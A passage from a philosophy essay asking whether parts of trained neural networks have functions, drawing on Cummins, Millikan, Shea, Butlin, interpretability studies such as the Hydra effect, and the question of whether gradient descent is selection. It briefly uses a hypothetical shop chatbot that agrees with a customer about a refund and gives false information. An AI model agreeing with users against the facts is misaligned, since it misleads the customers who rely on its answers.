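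One could exclude the tumour by counting only contributions to certain ends, as Dong and Piccinini do. On their account, a biological function is a regular contribution by a type of trait to one of an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Cummins considered a similar restriction, to effects that help an organism maintain its species, and rejected it. If pigeons lived without predators and with plenty of food, he argued, flying might only waste their energy, but biologists would still want to know how their wings enable them to fly, and would still speak of the functions of the bones and muscles involved. He also objected that saying which effects biologists are interested in does not explain why they call those effects functions.

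Cummins left organisation rather vague. In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001), Craver tried to make it more exact by combining Cummins's account with work on mechanisms. On his account, a part's role depends on its place in a mechanism whose parts interact, are arranged in space and time, and form levels, with smaller mechanisms inside larger ones. This seems to exclude the heart's weight, which would be the same whatever the heart did, but it does not exclude the tumour, whose growth also involves mechanisms.

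Craver also thinks that functions depend partly on the perspective of whoever ascribes them, though he regards the levels of a mechanism as real. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that these two views are inconsistent. Researchers identify mechanisms and their parts by their functions, so if the functions depend on a perspective, the levels do too.

### Parts that cannot do their job

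Cummins's first condition requires that x be able to φ. Pumping is therefore not the function of a heart too deformed to pump, and its failure to pump cannot be a malfunction. Millikan and Neander see this as a serious defect, since biologists still classify a deformed heart as a heart. They think the classification must rest on what hearts were selected to do.

Amundson and Lauder deny that biologists classify organs in this way. The patella covers the human knee, but anatomists use the same name for the corresponding bone in animals where it is too small to cover anything. Anatomists identify parts by their connections to other parts, their development in the embryo, and their fine structure. By these criteria, a human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are the same limb, although they do different jobs. In many vertebrates, including all mammals, a heart that had never pumped would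 still be recognisable under a microscope, because heart muscle has a structure that no other tissue shares.

This reply shows that one can identify a deformed heart without knowing what hearts were selected for, but not that anything is wrong with the heart. Amundson and Lauder accept that selected-effects theories analyze purpose and that causal-role theories do not. They claim only that anatomists can do their work without such an analysis. Anatomists also have a practical reason not to rely on past selection, which is hard to establish. Two biologists, Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl, tested models of insects with very short wings and found that the wings did not help with flight but did help warm the body. Early wings may therefore have spread because they kept insects warm, and nobody can say at what size selection for flight took over. By contrast, one can measure what a muscle does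 in a living fish.

Brandon Conley has proposed a causal-role account of malfunction. As Dong and Piccinini describe it, a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. A failing heart has the function of pumping because other hearts pump. This account suits hearts, which are numerous and vary independently, but it is harder to apply to a trained network. Every copy of a chatbot has the same weights, so a fault in one copy is a fault in all of them, and a network trained from a different random start need not contain a matching part. The standard for malfunction may have to come from outside the causal-role analysis, for instance from a deployment function.

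Cummins himself set such sources aside. He grants that people often identify a thing's function with what its designers meant it to do, and that in this sense a device can have the function of preventing accidents without being able to prevent any. But he thinks this sense is of little use to science, partly because some systems have no designers, and partly because real and intended function are likely to diverge in others, such as social institutions and complex computers.

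Neander came to doubt that causal-role theory fits even the scientific work its defenders say it fits. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that scientists who explain how bodies and brains operate use both her thinner notion of function and her richer one, and that neither is the notion Cummins defined. Millikan is more accommodating and thinks it is pointless to argue over the one correct analysis of function. She treats both her own proper functions and what she calls "Cummins functions" as useful in biology. This seems the right attitude to the deformed heart, because a doctor needs to know both that it lacks the causal role of pumping and that pumping is its proper function.

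### Taking a network apart

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out how it does what it does. They proceed much as Cummins describes. They choose something the network can do, break it into simpler steps, look for the components that carry out each step, and then interfere with a component to see what changes.

The interference is essential because a network's internal activity can carry information that the network does not use. In an older method, *probing*, researchers train a small separate program to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from that activity. Success shows only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might be able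 to tell from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does nothing with the word. A successful probe does not meet Cummins's second condition, because it does not show that the component helps to explain anything the network can do. To show that, one has to change the component while holding other things fixed and find that the network's behaviour changes, much as biologists do when they knock out a gene.

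Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (XAI means "explainable AI"), divides mechanistic explanation into decomposition into parts and operations, localisation of each operation in a part, and a sometimes optional stage of recomposition, in which researchers build a model from what they have learned. His fullest example is a 2021 study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They examined some units in its fifth convolutional layer that respond to curves. These curve detectors had emerged during training without anyone designing them, and the researchers wanted to know how the network detected curves in an image.

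They first displayed the weights into a curve detector from the layers before it. They did the same for the units in those layers, working back to the input, and sorted the units of the first five convolutional layers into families. In their account, the earliest units respond to small striped patches at a particular angle. Later units combine these into rudimentary lines, then into full lines and slight curves, and finally into curves.

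A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a step can work. Suppose a unit detects arches across three neighbouring patches of an image. It gives a weight of +1 to detectors for an upward slope in the left patch, a flat line in the middle patch and a downward slope in the right patch. It gives a weight of −1 to detectors for flat lines in the left and right patches. An arch activates the first three detectors, so the unit's total is 3. A straight horizontal line activates the flat-line detectors in all three patches, so the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the unit outputs 0 because units of this kind turn negative totals into zero. If a researcher disables the middle detector, the total for an arch falls from 3 to 2, so the detector's contribution is 1.

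Cammarata and colleagues then tested their account by recomposition, setting the weights of a blank network by hand to reproduce the families of units and the connections they had found. When shown the same artificial images, the hand-made curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. Anatomists can seldom test an account of a fish's jaw by building one from scratch.

The study also does well on Cummins's tests. Detecting a striped patch is simpler than detecting a curve, and the way the units are connected explains most of the network's ability to detect curves. The early units therefore have the function of detecting stripes at certain angles, relative to that ability. The curve detectors may also have a function relative to a larger ability, such as telling kinds of objects apart.

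Language models are harder to take apart, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Rabiza's other example is a 2023 study in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to describe the activity of one layer of a small language model as a combination of recurring patterns, or *features*. They obtained more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units, using activity recorded on 8 billion data points. Some features respond to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a human judge rated the features much easier to interpret than the units, and activating a feature had predictable effects on the model's output.

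The researchers could choose how many features to extract, and extracting more gives a finer picture, so what counts as a part depends partly on their choice. Cummins can accept this, since on his view functions are always relative to an analysis. It is more awkward for anyone who thinks that a network has one correct set of parts.

These results come from an image classifier and a small language model, and Rabiza's 2026 chapter still relies on them as proof that the method works. They show that researchers can analyse some networks as Cummins recommends, but not that a complete analysis of a large chatbot is feasible.

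### The Hydra effect

A component can have a function even if removing it makes no difference, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion weights. Each layer contains an *attention* block, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) block, which processes the information at one position. Every block adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score for each possible next token. The team used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right continuation is "baseball".

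The researchers measured each block's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the block's own output adds to the score of the model's top-ranked token. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when the block is disabled and the later layers run on the changed input. To disable a block, the researchers replaced its output with the same block's output on other prompts, averaging the results over 15 alternatives. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because disabling a block should also impair later blocks that rely on it.

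The later layers compensated. In one example, the researchers disabled the attention block in layer 18, and the attention block in layer 20 then contributed much more. They named the effect after the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew new heads when one was cut off. MLP blocks in the late layers also compensated. They normally lower the score of the favoured token, and they lowered it less once the block that had been raising it was disabled.

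In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so disabling a block that had been adding 10 points would typically lower the score by only about 3. Compensation was most closely linked to the intervention's effects at layer 23, where it accounted for 92 per cent of their variance and came almost entirely from the MLP blocks.

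The study also showed that this compensation can occur without *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues had found "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller language model. These parts of attention blocks take over when others are disabled, and Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout was the cause. The DeepMind model compensated even though its developers had not used dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to the effect in GPT-2 Small.

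McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, which would make it useful for other components to be able to compensate. They tested only one model with one kind of prompt, and they examined whole blocks rather than the smaller units inside them.

Does a spare part have a function while it is adding nothing? The case raises this question more clearly than hearts or jaws do. In the researchers' toy model, one part passes on the input, and a second part adds nothing while the first works but supplies the whole input if the first fails. With an input of 5, the output is 5 whether or not the first part works.

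On Cummins's definition, whether the spare part has a function depends on which ability one is explaining. An explanation of how the intact system produces 5 does not need to mention the spare part, so relative to that ability it has no function. But the system can also produce 5 after losing its main part, and an explanation of that ability has to cite the spare. The definition requires only that a part be able to do something, not that it currently do it, so the idle part already has the function of standing in. Cummins's kidneys are not quite parallel, because both work all the time. The attention block in layer 20 of the DeepMind model is not quite parallel either, because it already contributes something and only its capacity to contribute more is unused.

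Biologists have also disagreed about unused capacities. According to Amundson and Lauder, the anatomists Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert counted every capacity that a structure's form gives it as a function, whether or not the animal ever uses it. They were willing to study a muscle at 40 per cent of its resting length even if it never contracts by more than 10 per cent in the animal's life. Other anatomists attend mainly to functions that animals use. Bock was interested in unused capacities because they can later allow a structure to take on a new job.

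The language model's spare capacity is odder than the muscle's, because nobody disables a chatbot's layers in ordinary use. This is not a problem for Cummins, who never required that an ability be useful. A selected-effects theorist would need to know whether standing in for a broken part ever helped the network during training. If the researchers' conjecture is right, it did, and the theorist could say that the capacity's function is backup, provided that training counts as selection. Otherwise, the capacity may be an accident.

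The MLP blocks that lower the score of the favoured token seem to hinder the model's ability to name the right sport. They may still contribute to some other ability, such as giving probabilities that are neither too high nor too low. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the late layers recalibrate the output in this way.

### Does taking a network apart reveal purposes?

Rabiza claims more for this kind of analysis than Cummins did. He calls deep networks *teleofunctional mechanisms*, meaning mechanisms defined by their purposes. Stricter philosophers of mechanism want an explanation to specify the physical parts involved, but a network is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza replies that an analysis of a network is a *mechanism sketch*, which deliberately omits physical detail. He borrows Piccinini's example of a Turing machine, an imaginary computer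 that reads and writes letters on a tape. Its parts have functions even if nobody ever builds it.

His argument for purposes is that people design computing systems to compute, which means to manipulate variables according to rules. Deep networks do this, and their components work together to do it. He concludes that these coordinated activities make up the network's teleofunctional capacities, and that finding out whether the network is fulfilling its function requires breaking it down into its components.

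In this argument, though, the purpose comes from the design, not from breaking the system down into parts. One could accept everything Cammarata and colleagues found and still deny that the curve detectors are for anything, just as Amundson and Lauder can describe what a jaw muscle does without saying that it has a purpose. Rabiza observes that designers often do not anticipate the roles components take on, which invites Hurshman's objection that such components get no functions from anyone's intentions.

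Computing is also too general a purpose to account for most failures, because a system can compute the mapping correctly and still give a wrong answer. Rabiza's account allows for miscomputation, such as when the hardware flips a digit, but the shop's chatbot miscomputed nothing when it agreed about the refund. To count its answer as a failure, we need a more specific purpose, such as giving customers correct information.

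Rabiza could reply, in line with *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, that components share in whatever more specific job people give the network. That is reasonable, but it relies on two sources of evidence. Taking the network apart shows which components led the chatbot to agree with the customer, but we can tell whether agreeing was a fault only from the purposes of the people who built or use the chatbot. The analysis of those components would be the same if the shop had wanted a chatbot that agreed with everyone.

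## Whether training is a selection process

On selected-effects theories, only things with a history of selection have functions, so whether these theories apply to the parts of a trained network depends on whether training is a selection process. In natural selection, the standard case, individuals in a population differ from one another, some leave more offspring because of these differences, and the offspring inherit them.

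Ordinary training has no such population. There is only one network, and it leaves no offspring. At each gradient step, the training program applies the same rule to every weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The *slope* is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight alone increases, and the *learning rate* is a small number the engineers choose. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. If the slope were −2, the new weight would be 0.52. Engineers call this procedure *gradient descent*. The slope already gives the direction, so the program doesn't try both values and keep the better one.

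### Instruction and selection

Biologists distinguish *selection*, which favours the fitting members of an existing range of variants, from *instruction*, in which the environment shapes a thing directly. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* quotes the immunologist Niels Jerne, who listed cases where biologists had assumed instruction and then found selection. For example, they once thought that a foreign substance in the body instructs the formation of antibodies against it, but it selects from patterns that the body already has. Jerne asked whether learning by the nervous system might also be selective.

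Gradient descent looks more like instruction than selection. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token, and each training step makes that token more likely, even if the model would almost never have chosen it. The improvement comes from outside the network, and no existing variant of the network had it.

But gradient descent also differs from instruction as immunologists once imagined it. On the old theory, a foreign substance gave an antibody its shape before the antibody had done anything, whereas a weight changes according to how it affects the network's predictions. So training has the feature that interested Wright, since weights have their values partly because of what they do, but it seems to lack competing variants.

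Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, explains why he thinks a synapse must compete with rivals to gain a function. He contrasts the selection of synapses with *neural construction*, which includes changes that follow Hebb's rule. Construction is what he calls "directed", in that it tends to put synapses where the brain will use them, so there is less need to eliminate useless ones afterwards. Garson criticises Papineau and Godfrey-Smith for not separating a synapse that grows stronger because of its effects from one that does so *at the expense of another*. Nearly all synapses that form through activity reinforce themselves, so without this distinction nearly all of them would have functions. He compares them to obesity, which reinforces itself by encouraging a sedentary life, though nobody thinks that this is its function.

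Garson's argument seems to count against gradient descent, which is far more directed than neural construction, but his worry is about processes that reinforce themselves whether or not they achieve anything. A synapse that grows stronger through use may do so even if its signals don't help the animal. Gradient descent moves a weight only in the direction that would lower the loss, so it distinguishes good effects from bad ones, unlike the process that sustains obesity.

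### Do weights compete?

Garson's current definition requires the members of a population to affect one another through their use of a common resource, as synapses do when they compete for a muscle fibre. Weights affect one another during training, even though the program calculates each slope with the others held fixed. For example, a tiny network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output is 2*a* + *b*. The correct output is 1, and both weights start at 0. If the loss is half the square of the error, the rule raises *a* by learning rate × 2 × error, and *b* by learning rate × error. Since *a* grows twice as fast, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2 when the error reaches 0, whereas *b* would have grown to 1 without *a*.

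The error works like a limited supply of food, because each weight can grow only while some error remains, and *a* uses up most of it. But both weights are still there at the end, so neither has outlasted the other.

One could reply that a weight of zero is equivalent to no connection. Developers often add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a connection lasts only if training keeps restoring it. Connections that contribute little then fade while others remain, much as a young rat loses its surplus synapses. This comes closer to differential retention. But it would be strange if the parts of a network had functions only when its engineers used weight decay.

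### Functions from feedback

Other philosophers do not require rivals. Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, calls an output of a system a *stabilised function* if producing it has systematically done at least one of three things:

1. contributed to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
2. contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it;
3. contributed to the survival of the organism that produces it.

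Shea gives a list because he thinks any single condition as broad as Wright's assigns functions to too many things. One of his examples is a small rock that stays in place on a river bed because it holds a larger rock in place above it.

The second condition is the one that matters for networks. In Shea's example, a person learns to press the F key when one image appears and the J key when another does, because correct presses earn points that she can exchange for money. The points explain why she has this habit, even if we do not know why people want money. But Shea excludes a habit that someone picks up merely by watching others, without feedback. Pretraining can look like this, since the model learns to continue texts as people have continued them.

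Another of his examples suggests that pretraining does count. People wearing goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to the left miss at first when they reach for a target. Over a series of attempts they correct their reach, and Shea treats this as learning with feedback. A model in pretraining also makes an attempt, misses by some amount and changes accordingly, but the training program, not the model, measures the miss and makes the correction.

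Shea is mainly interested in *task functions*. For an output to be a task function, the system must also produce it robustly, across a range of inputs and relevant conditions. Design can replace feedback. For example, engineers could build a robot that finds a power source by many routes and uses the energy to blow itself up. Blowing itself up would be the robot's task function, even though no feedback could have taught it to do this. A chatbot can therefore get task functions from its designers, its training or both.

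However, Shea assigns functions to the outputs of whole systems. In *Replies to Reviewers*, he says that when a rat finds food in a maze, the feedback reinforces the rat's internal computations and its behaviour together. Under his definition, recognising curves would be a function of a network that had learned to do it, but the definition would not by itself give each curve detector a function.

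Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, builds on Shea's theory but also gives functions to internal features, including combinations of weights. He describes natural selection and learning as processes with the same five elements. The table lists these elements for two networks he discusses: AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 categories, and DQN, which plays Atari video games.

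| Element | Natural selection | Training AlexNet | Training DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing whose features persist or change | A population | The network | The network |
| Environment | The habitat | A set of labelled images | The game |
| Input | Conditions facing a generation | An image | The screen |
| Output | Effects of the organisms' traits | A probability for each category | A joystick move |
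| Feedback | How many offspring survive | The correct label | The change in score and the next screen |

On Butlin's account, a feature's function is the effect that made the feature stable by producing the right kind of feedback. If training preserved certain weights in AlexNet because the pattern of activity they produce leads it to label pandas correctly, those weights have the function of producing correct panda labels.

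Butlin admits that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect. AlexNet fits the scheme awkwardly, because its outputs do nothing to the environment except prompt feedback. He also says that training preserves combinations of weights with the right effects and modifies those with the wrong ones, but a gradient step changes nearly every weight. His description is more accurate over a long period, because once a combination does well, the gradient is usually close to zero and later steps change the weights little.

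Shea and Butlin think that a thing has a function if feedback on its effects explains why it is there. Garson thinks it must also have outdone something else. His extra condition is meant to exclude rocks, leaks and obesity, but Shea and Butlin exclude these too, by listing the kinds of process that count. Garson's single condition is more elegant than their list, but it is hard to see why a process that adjusts each part according to its effect on performance should fail to confer functions just because nothing was outdone. Garson himself made a similar objection to the older theory when he called its copying requirement arbitrary.

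Millikan's derived functions are another way a trained system could have functions. Butlin points out that every real form of learning has a function of its own, from evolution or from design. Engineers design training procedures to lower the loss, so whatever such a procedure produces in the normal way could inherit that function. But inherited functions can be very vague. In Shea's example, a mechanism that evolved to recognise people by their faces gives an infant's new ability the specific function of tracking a particular person. Classical conditioning, which associates things that occur together, gives a new association only the function of tracking something useful. Gradient descent is at least as general as conditioning, so a circuit's derived function would be little more than to help lower the loss, which doesn't specify how the circuit helps.

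### Mutation and gradient descent

The contrast between instruction and selection also turns out to be less sharp mathematically than it looks. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, study a network that changes by random mutation. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the network's loss.
2. Add a small random number to every weight.
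3. Keep the change if the loss has not risen. If it has risen by an amount *d*, keep the change with probability e^(−β*d*), and otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Repeat.

The number β determines how strict the procedure is. In the strictest version, it rejects every change that raises the loss.

An example with one weight shows why this resembles gradient descent. Suppose the slope is 2, β is 10 and each mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. A downward mutation lowers the loss by 0.02, so the procedure always keeps it. An upward mutation raises the loss by 0.02, and the procedure keeps it with probability e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. The weight therefore moves down by about 0.0009 per mutation on average, even though the procedure never calculates the slope. On a steeper slope, the procedure would reject more upward mutations, so the weight would move further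 on average.

Whitelam and colleagues prove the general result for mutations drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ². As the mutations become smaller, the average path over many runs approaches that of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. A single run follows the same path with random noise added. The strictest version corresponds to a form of gradient descent that uses only the direction of the slope, not its steepness. The proof does not depend on the network's layout, and in simulations the correspondence also held for mutations of realistic size.

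The mutation procedure needs no population. It compares only the current network and a mutated version, and keeps one of them because of its effect on the loss. This is selection in a minimal sense, since one thing persists instead of another. If it gives functions to parts of the network, one would expect gradient descent to do so too, because on average gradient descent makes the same changes as the mutation procedure, for the same reason.

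A strict selected-effects theorist can object that function depends on actual history, and that in gradient descent the losing mutants never existed. Swampman's heart is exactly like a heart with the right history, yet it lacks a function. But no earlier pumping explains why Swampman's heart is there, whereas a weight's effect on the loss does explain the weight's value. The mathematical result cannot show that gradient descent is selection, but it weakens the claim that the missing mutants make an important difference.

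### Answers as variants

The variants are easier to find in reinforcement learning. The model draws its tokens at random, so it gives different answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score well. The simplest form of this training can reward an answer only if the model already produces it at least occasionally, and this reliance on existing variants is what distinguishes selection in Jerne's examples.

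Suppose a model gives answer A or B, each with probability 0.5, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. A single adjustable number *z*, called a *logit*, sets the probability *p* of answer A by the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and *z* starts at 0. The average reward equals *p*, and its slope with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 at the start. To increase the reward, the program takes a step of size 1 up the slope, which raises *z* to 0.25 and *p* to about 0.56. This is a *policy-gradient* step, where the policy is the set of probabilities with which the model chooses its answers. In practice the average is unknown, so the program works from samples. Starting from *z* = 0, it raises *z* by 0.5 if it draws A and leaves *z* unchanged if it draws B, for an average increase of 0.25.

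Evolutionary theorists describe selection with the *replicator equation*. As Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write it, an option's share of the population changes at this rate:

rate of change = share × (payoff of the option − average payoff)

In biology, the share is the proportion of individuals with some trait, and the payoff is their fitness. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Bloembergen and colleagues with an equivalence between populations and policies. Under this equivalence, one can treat a model's probability of giving an answer as that answer's share.

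The ordinary policy gradient resembles this equation but, as Hennes and colleagues show, multiplies by the share one extra time, so it raises the probability of a rare answer very slowly. If A starts at 0.01 in the example above, a step of size 1 raises it only to 0.0101. The *natural* policy gradient corrects for this by measuring a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the logit. A natural step of size 1 takes A from 0.01 to 0.027, or from 0.5 to 0.73. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the exact replicator equation from the natural gradient for a fixed set of options with fixed rewards. *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) proves a similar result for traits that vary continuously, such as height, provided that they follow a bell curve.

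If a test tube starts with equal numbers of two strains of bacteria, and one strain multiplies by e, or about 2.72, in an hour while the other does not grow, the first strain's share is then 2.72/3.72, which matches the figure of 0.73.

Answers A and B compete in a stronger sense than the two strains of bacteria do. If food is unlimited, the second strain stays as numerous as before, and Garson accepts that the two strains are then not one population on his definition, because neither affects the other. A model gives one reply at a time, so the more often it gives A, the less often it gives B. J. Z. Young proposed a similar process for animals in 1964. In his model, as Garson describes it, synapses at first produce behaviour at random. Success then strengthens the synapse that produced the successful behaviour and weakens those that produce contrary behaviour.

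The exact equation holds only in the simplest cases. A language model has no separate logit for each possible answer. All its answers depend on the same weights, so rewarding one also changes the probabilities of others, including answers to different questions. The variants that reinforcement learning selects among are the model's possible answers, while gradient steps adjust the circuits that produce them. The case for selection is therefore stronger for the model's behaviour than for its parts.

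### Functions and goals

Butlin thinks that reinforcement learning also gives the whole system goals, which AlexNet lacks. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency. For Dretske, a bird's pecking at a red pellet is an action if the bird learned to peck because some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets. AlexNet passes this test. It learned to answer "panda" when it is in a certain internal state because that state correlates with pictures of pandas. Yet it seems wrong to call AlexNet an agent. It has the function of classifying images, but hearts have functions too, and they are not agents.

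According to Butlin, AlexNet cannot learn that one output can be useful for the sake of a later one. Its label for one image has no effect on which image comes next, and its feedback gives only the correct label for the current image. DQN's moves change what appears on the screen, and its feedback is only the change in score, not the correct move. A move that scores nothing may still be the only way to reach a high score later.

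DQN deals with this by estimating the value of each move in each situation, meaning the total reward that should follow. After each move, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next move, discounted slightly because it lies in the future. Suppose going through a door earns nothing, but picking up a treasure in the next room earns 10. All estimates start at 0, each adjustment covers half the gap, and the discount is 10 per cent. On the first visit, the estimate for picking up the treasure rises from 0 to 5, while the estimate for the door stays at 0. On the second visit, the estimate for the door rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. If staying outside would earn 1 immediately, DQN now picks the door instead.

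On Butlin's view, DQN goes through the door *because* this leads to reward later, so the whole system has a goal. DQN's parts have functions, as AlexNet's do, but DQN also has a goal. Butlin does not generally attribute goals to systems that only learn which of several options brings the most reward, since their choices do not affect the situations they face. The model that learned to prefer A to B is one of these. Giving answer A could be a stabilised function of that model, but the model would have no goal.

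Butlin's account of agency depends on history in the same way as selected-effects theories of function. Suppose supervised learning is used to train a network to copy the recorded moves of a trained DQN. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, even if it plays identically. A move's usefulness explains why the original makes it, but affects the copy only through the examples. An agent remains one if engineers freeze its weights after training, because its outputs still come from the right kind of learning. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent when he first appeared.

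This distinction doesn't matter for predicting how the two networks will play. Butlin's defence is that theories based on present causes have trouble separating AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. This is a fair point about AlexNet and DQN, but it is less persuasive for systems that reason at length before they act, because their present workings may be enough to identify a goal.

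### Language models after reinforcement learning

In 2022, Butlin concluded that language models with only pretraining are not agents. He held that producing outputs for the sake of later ones requires training in which outputs affect later inputs, and a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs. In pretraining, the next token always comes from the text, not from the model's own output. The model therefore never learned to choose some words in order to make others possible, though it might seem to do so in use, when each token it produces becomes part of its input.

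His argument did not extend to models with further training. He noted that developers had already improved some models by reinforcement learning, such as InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human judgments of its responses. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training for leading models, and much of it involves tasks with many steps. A model may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, with a reward only if the final version passes its tests. Its outputs affect what it sees next, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. It may learn to print intermediate results because this helps it find a mistake later.

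By Butlin's standard, a model trained this way has goals. The training algorithm doesn't have to predict where each step leads. Butlin's example is Monte Carlo control, which records the total reward that followed each move and comes to favour moves with high totals. He counts this as enough for agency because a move's consequences affect the total.

The answer is less clear for a model that gets rewards only for single replies. If its outputs are whole replies, it is choosing between options like A and B. If its outputs are tokens, each one changes the input for the next, and the reward evaluates the sequence. Butlin's conditions do not settle which description is right, though he treats words as the outputs when he discusses pretraining.

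Even a model with many-step training may not be an agent in everything it does. Butlin says systems become agents gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of their outputs, and that some of an agent's outputs are not actions. Pretraining may almost entirely explain why a model can state that Paris is in France, while reinforcement learning explains why it checks its code.

The case of the copied game-player also now arises in practice. Developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called *distillation*. If the larger model learned by reinforcement to test its code and the smaller one only imitated the results, then on Butlin's account only the larger one has a goal. The smaller model's habit of testing could still have a function, because the feedback in supervised training is enough to give it one.

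### Choosing among trained models

Selection in the plain sense also takes place around training, when developers choose which model to keep. They may train several versions with different data or settings, and they save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights from various stages of a run. They test the candidates, release one and abandon most of the others. Sometimes they continue training from the best checkpoint, which gives it something like offspring. The candidates differ, they compete for computing time and release, and their performance explains which survive.

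Choosing among checkpoints gives a function to the model as a whole more directly than gradient descent does. Suppose a company tests five checkpoints of a shop's chatbot and releases the one that gives the fewest false answers about refunds. That model is in use because it answers accurately, even if every gradient step rewarded something else. The choice explains much less about the model's parts, because it favours all the circuits in the chosen checkpoint at once, including any that make no difference to refunds, and gradient descent had already built them. The people choosing also have reasons for their choice, so in this case the history of selection and the designers' intentions will usually point to the same function.

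## What pretraining, post-training and deployment each select for

If Shea and Butlin are right, and feedback on a thing's effects is enough to give it a function, then a language model's functions depend on what the feedback measured. Pretraining measures how well the model predicts text. Post-training measures how well its answers satisfy raters or pass tests. During deployment there may be no measurement, although users' reactions are sometimes used in further training.

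### The argument from text prediction

The pretraining loss is an average over single tokens. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over every place t, of log p(token t | tokens 1 to t − 1)

Here p is the model's probability for the token that came at position t. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows in the training text. Suppose many texts discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and 70 per cent of them wrongly say yes. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61. A model that gives "yes" only 0.1 is closer to the truth, but its average loss is about 1.64, so gradient descent would move it towards the popular mistake.

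From this one can argue that a language model is only for predicting text:

1. A thing's function is the effect for which selection kept it.
2. Pretraining keeps or changes weights only according to their effect on the loss, which depends only on how well the model predicts text.
3. So the only proper function a pretrained model has is to predict text.

Something like this argument underlies the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, discusses a related argument, that a system that only predicts missing words can't capture their meanings. He replies that the vectors with which models represent words have also proved the best starting point for translation and many other tasks that involve meaning. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the vectors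 capture nothing about meaning, but it doesn't answer the argument above, because a thing can be useful for a job without having been kept for it, as WD-40 is useful as a lubricant.

The parts of a model could have functions other than prediction even if pretraining scores the model only on prediction. Natural selection also has a single measure of success, roughly the number of surviving offspring, but the heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping is how past hearts helped. Similarly, the function of a component in a network would be whatever it did that lowered the loss. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook. Some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word in it, so training on prediction could select for the ability to track features of the physical world.

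Goldstein and Levinstein also think it doesn't matter that gradient descent adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutation is random. In both cases, they say, optimisation creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. But even when the whole process has a clear goal, one has to look inside the network to find out what any part contributes to it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's *proximate* function, which they take to be "plainly next-token prediction", from its *ultimate* functions, the broader goals it serves by predicting tokens, such as describing real states of affairs. These labels suit post-training, where developers want accurate answers and the model produces them token by token. In pretraining the order is reversed, since tracking the world is useful only because it improves prediction. Selected-effects theorists can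 accept either order because they already allow functions to form chains, as when the heart supplies the body with oxygen by pumping blood.

### When tracking the world lowers the loss

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively than they do about post-training, that pretraining alone can select for states that track the world. They reason that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model could in principle memorise sequences of words, but it needs fewer resources if it works out what situation the words describe and predicts from that. They connect this with a mathematical result by Delétang and colleagues, who showed that lowering the prediction loss is equivalent to finding a more compact encoding of the text. If a text describes a structured situation, a compact encoding will tend to use that structure.

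Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules. They then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they altered this internal state as if a disc had changed sides, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

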